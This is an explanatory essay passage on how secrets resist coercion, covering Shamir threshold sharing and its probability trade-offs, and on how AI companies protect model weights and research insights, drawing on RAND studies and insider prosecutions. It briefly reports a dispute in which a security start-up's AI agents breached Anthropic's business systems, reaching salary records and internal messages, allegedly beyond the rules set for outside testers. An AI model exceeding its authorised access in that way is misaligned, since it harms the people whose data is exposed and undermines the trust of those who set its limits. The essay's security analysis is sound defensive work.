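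The first reader to comment on *Subconscious Keys* asked why the police wouldn't just force the suspect to log in as usual. Bojinov and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker, after capturing a user and learning what they can, has to take the test alone and in person, in front of a guard who checks for electronic aids. They acknowledge that if the system allowed remote logins, an attacker could make the user log in and then take over the session. Their scenario also leaves out an attacker who holds the user's family hostage and sends the user in to take the test. A guard might notice that something was wrong, but the password wouldn't help prevent the attack.

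### Splitting the key

Threshold control requires a set number of people to act together, and it works even when everyone is willing to reveal what they know. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) shows how to divide a key into n shares so that any k of them recover the key and k − 1 reveal nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any three of five people should be able to recover it. The owner picks a random quadratic curve that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 3x + 2x², and gives each person one point on it. The values at x = 1 to 5 are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Three points determine the curve, so the first three holders can calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Two points are not enough, because for every possible secret there is a curve that passes through both points and has that secret as its value at x = 0. Shamir does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime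 number (101 would do here), which makes all possible secrets equally likely.

Suppose an attacker pressures all five holders, and each gives in with probability 0.2, independently of the others. With a single keyholder, the attacker would succeed 20% of the time. Giving each of the five a full copy of the key raises that chance to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, because the attacker needs only one of them to give in. Giving them shares instead, with three needed to recover the key, lowers it to 5.8%.

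Shares can also go missing. The last column of the table assumes that each holder independently has a 5% chance of losing theirs.

| Shares needed, out of five | Attacker gets the key | Owner loses the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.67% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 23% |

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the professional body for cryptographers, couldn't count the votes in its own election. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, the system needed all three parts, and one trustee had lost theirs. The association cancelled the election, reran it over the following month and announced that two of the three trustees would be enough in future (IACR, 2025). That makes another such failure much less likely, but it also lets two trustees decrypt votes without the third. If each trustee independently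 gave in to pressure with probability 0.2, the change would raise an attacker's chance of decrypting the votes from 0.8% to 10.4%.

Delay is another drawback, because somebody has to find three holders every time the company needs the key. Shamir warned that giving each member a veto can paralyse a group. People are then tempted to add an emergency shortcut, such as a spare set of shares in one manager's safe, and that manager becomes the new target. Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 77 papers on recovering lost keys in cryptocurrency and finance, and warn that recovery must not open an easier path for theft or coercion. They found only three user studies in those papers, and call the evidence on recovery under stress weak.

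The 5.8% figure depends heavily on the holders giving in independently of one another, which real holders often wouldn't do. They may share a manager who can order them to cooperate, or live in a country whose police can arrest all five on the same morning. An attacker who kidnaps one holder, or a holder's child, also puts pressure on the others.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of an event that makes all five give in together, and that each person's overall chance of giving in is still 20%. An attacker who needs three shares now succeeds 11% of the time, almost twice as often as before. Raising the threshold to all five only lowers this to 10%, because the shared event still makes everyone give in. Choosing holders who have little in common helps more. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) recommends separating key material across people and places, with policies for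 coercion and emergencies. Shamir's method also lets the owner issue new shares of the same secret. If enough holders then destroy their old shares, the old shares become useless to an attacker who collects them one at a time.

These designs protect the holder from coercion only if the attacker knows in advance that pressure on one person can't deliver the secret. One reader of *Subconscious Keys* wrote that if somebody threatened him with a rubber hose, he would like to be able to tell them what they wanted to know. Another replied that an attacker who believed he couldn't tell them wouldn't threaten him. Threshold control has an advantage here because a company can announce that using a key takes three people without naming the holders. The owner of a deniable disk gains nothing by announcing the feature, since doing so makes people suspect a hidden key.

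## What does the rule imply for AI companies guarding model weights and research secrets?

An AI company has to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. It also has to protect its algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how used to build better models, much of which researchers carry in their heads. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but it can't protect what an employee remembers.

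### Why encrypting the weights is not enough

A computer has to decrypt a model's weights and load them into memory before the model can answer questions. A popular model answers questions all day, so its decrypted weights are always in memory on many machines. Some engineers have to run and repair those machines, and an attacker who wins over one of them may never need the key. A company can use threshold control to require two people's approval before anyone copies the weights file, but it can't have two people approve every answer the model gives.

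Some newer chips keep data encrypted until it reaches a protected area inside the processor, which even the machine's administrator shouldn't be able to read. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, recommended this approach, known as confidential computing. It denies access to many engineers, but an attacker can still target the people who write and approve the software that runs inside the protected area.

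Weights are easier to guard than most secrets because they are large. RAND assumed that a frontier model takes up terabytes. A thief would need about four and a half hours to send out a two-terabyte file over a connection that carries a billion bits a second. If the company limited outgoing data to ten million bits a second, the same theft would take over 18 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit is harder to enforce on machines that serve customers, because they also have to send out the model's answers.

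A page of text would pass through the same slow connection in a few thousandths of a second, and some insights fit on a page. In a second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal one.

Stealing model weights or research secrets could save a thief a great deal of money. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) at 2024 prices. For research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival whose methods are two years out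 of date needs eight times as much computing power to get the same result.

### What the experts told RAND

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. Five involve human intelligence (getting information through people), including extortion. Each method needed either evidence that it had worked against some digital system or expert testimony that it had been used in secret or was likely to emerge, so the list doesn't show that anyone has stolen weights through extortion.

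The experts also scored how feasible each method would be for five levels of attacker. They agreed that insiders matter, but their views on human intelligence differed widely. The published scores are rounded averages, which can hide such disagreement. If half the experts think a method is easy and half think it nearly impossible, the average score is moderate difficulty, which none of them believes. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and only two of the 32 specialized in insider threats.

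The 2026 study uses the same five levels of attacker and describes what it would take to protect an insight from each.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources | What protecting an insight requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic security |
| 2 | Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Good corporate practice, with access on a need-to-know basis |
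| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Formal classification, an insider-threat programme, separated networks |
| 4 | Leading state agency, ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated facilities, intensive vetting, limits on travel and communication |
| 5 | Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Stricter separation still, probably with government help |

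The second study drew on a workshop with 20 experts in May 2025 and lists 44 attack vectors. Human intelligence was the top concern, and participants rated it highly feasible for attackers at every level, including the amateur with $1,000. This fits the argument that attackers choose the easiest route, since an amateur has little chance of breaking into a well-run data centre but might get a researcher talking at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also stress accidental leaks, in which an employee says too much in a talk or at a party without being pressured.

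Both studies report what experts think attackers could do, not how often attackers do it, so a method that is easy to imagine may score highly even if hardly anyone uses it.

### What insiders are known to have done

The best-known leaks of model weights did not require force. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, whose weights had leaked permanently. In 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the weights soon appeared online. In 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed another leak and blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer.

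The most prominent prosecution over AI secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. He copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to trial evidence summarised in VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The material described the hardware and software that Google uses to train large models. A young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit Ding when he started copying, and he later founded his own.

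In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding's lawyer had told the jury that he never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them.

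Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison. Business Today (2026) reported that Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months, plus two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing. The sentence suggests that an insider weighing the legal risk should not expect the statutory maximum. The US government has since tried to deter others by imposing sanctions in October on Ding's start-up, on a Chinese investment firm called MiraclePlus and on three entities connected to that firm.

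Ding's case shows that an employee with ordinary access could copy confidential files for 11 months and still be working at the company eight months later. If he did nothing with the documents, though, we can't learn much from the case about how much damage a theft can do.

The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, concerns an alleged attempt to record executives' conversations. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in a conference room where executives often discussed unpublished research and product plans. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says the device had been there for about two days and its contents were encrypted. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had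 no authority to attend meetings there.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027. OpenAI has found no proof that he took source code or customer data, and TechSpot reported in October that the company saw no sign of access to model weights.

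Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, but they have pointed to links with Saudi Arabia. They allege that he was in frequent contact with a member of the royal family and that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets his wife and son used to leave the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his entire bond.

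On 24 November a judge nevertheless agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence argues that prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors reply that nobody should assume their investigation is complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

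Neither Ding's case nor Alfozan's is known to involve coercion. Both support the broader rule that secrets can get out through people, but we can't use them to estimate how often anyone threatens an AI researcher. A victim who gives in has strong reasons to keep quiet, and so does the employer.

Software can be an easier way in than people. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for outside testers, which Cathedral disputes. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet,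 October 2026) covers the dispute. Cathedral did not need to bribe or deceive anyone at Anthropic. As AI makes this kind of break-in easier, attackers have less reason to risk approaching an employee. But salary records and internal messages could also help an attacker choose whom to approach.

### Making one employee less useful to an attacker

The simplest defence is to give fewer people direct access to the weights. Most employees who work with a model need to run it or experiment on it, which they can do without being able to read the whole file. RAND therefore recommends keeping the weights on a small number of closely watched systems and giving staff access through software that makes the weights hard to copy. If copying also requires approval from two people, an attacker has to get both to cooperate or find a way around the rule.

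None of this works for an insight that a researcher has to understand to use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues instead make compartmentalization their central principle, so that people learn only the secrets they need for their own work.

Suppose a company has 500 researchers and ten secret projects, and each researcher independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking everything they know in a given year. If everyone knows about every project, there is a 39% chance that all ten leak. If the company assigns 50 people to each project and tells them nothing about the others, the chance that any particular project leaks falls to about 5%. The chance that at least one project leaks is still 39%, because 500 people still each know a secret, but each person can now leak only one project instead of all ten.

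Limits on what each employee knows also change what an attacker can gain by threatening someone, provided the attacker knows about the limits. A researcher who knows about one project in ten is a less attractive target than one who knows about them all. Executives, who usually need to know about every project, and the rooms where they meet become more attractive targets by comparison.

Vetting checks people before they get access, and can reveal debts or undisclosed ties to a competitor. But someone who was trustworthy when hired may be in trouble five years later, so a company also needs to make it easy for staff to ask for help. Extortion works best on people who are afraid to tell anyone. An employer can reduce that fear by promising that staff who report a threat promptly will keep their jobs, and by offering legal help, money or protection for their families. The employer also has to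 act on the reports. When John Walker's ex-wife turned him in, the FBI at first failed to act.

AI companies have adopted some of these measures. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its most capable model, including limits on the rate of outgoing data and two-person approval for access to weights. It aimed them mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Its safety policy at the time explicitly excluded states that specifically target the company, for example by compromising an insider. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted sensitive projects to selected staff and blocked outside internet connections by default.

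The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale and recommended up to level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. This recommendation is a goal, and outsiders can't easily check whether a company has reached it.

### What the precautions cost

Researchers often make progress by talking to people on other projects. In the example above, compartments cut the number of colleagues each researcher can freely discuss secret work with from 499 to 49. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that levels 4 and 5 would change how a company operates, and they expect security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights. They think levels 1 and 2 impose little burden, and that level 3 is probably achievable without changing a company beyond recognition. So the objection is much stronger against defences designed to stop a state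 than against basic ones.

If dividing research secrets into compartments slows a company's progress by 10%, the company loses 1.2 months of progress a year. Suppose a theft would give a rival 12 months of progress, and the company considers a month gained by the rival as bad as a month lost. By this rough calculation, compartments are worthwhile if they reduce the yearly chance of such a theft by more than ten percentage points. A company that relies only on this calculation will probably do too little to protect its secrets, because the calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else if the thief uses the stolen work to build something dangerous.

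Because thieves are rare, monitoring staff can cast suspicion mostly on innocent people. Suppose two of a company's 5,000 employees are stealing secrets, and monitoring software catches 90% of thieves while wrongly flagging 2% of everyone else. It will flag about 100 innocent people and probably both thieves, so about 98% of the people flagged will be innocent. Employees who know this may resent the monitoring or leave. The company can reduce the harm by watching the systems that hold the weights more closely than people's messages, and by having a person look into each alert before accusing anyone.

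The hardest objection is that publicity about cases like those of Ding, who is Chinese, and Alfozan, who is Saudi, can make colleagues from the same countries look suspect. Two prosecutions can't show that one nationality is more likely to steal, especially if investigators look harder at some groups than others. Employers do have reason for concern, since a government can more easily threaten someone whose parents live within its reach. But that makes the employee a potential victim, and treating them as a suspect gives them a reason to hide a threat from their employer. Rules that apply to everyone with the same access would also cover an American like Walker.

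### Pressure on the company itself

An attacker with enough power can ignore the employees and put pressure on the company. Splitting control among several people doesn't help much if the chief executive can tell them all to approve a transfer. In Britain, for instance, a notice requiring a company to disclose a key normally goes to a senior officer.

Investors and suppliers have no such legal power, but a company that urgently needs money or chips may find it hard to refuse them. An investor could ask for detailed technical briefings as a condition of funding, and the company could agree without anyone breaking the law. A company can prepare by stating in its contracts what investors are entitled to see and by not relying on a single funder or supplier. It can also require its board to approve any exception, which at least makes it harder for one executive to give in quietly.

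A company has much less room to resist the government of the country where it operates. It can insist on a written order, challenge the order in court and keep a record of what it handed over. Whether it should be able to do more is a political question. Some people would worry about a government that could seize the most capable AI models, while others would worry more about a private company that could refuse a lawful order.

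Stronger security can make this dilemma worse. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some measures at levels 4 and 5, such as vetting staff to government standards, may be impossible without government help. A company that accepts this help becomes harder for foreign spies to penetrate, but it gives its own government more influence over whom it can employ and how it works.
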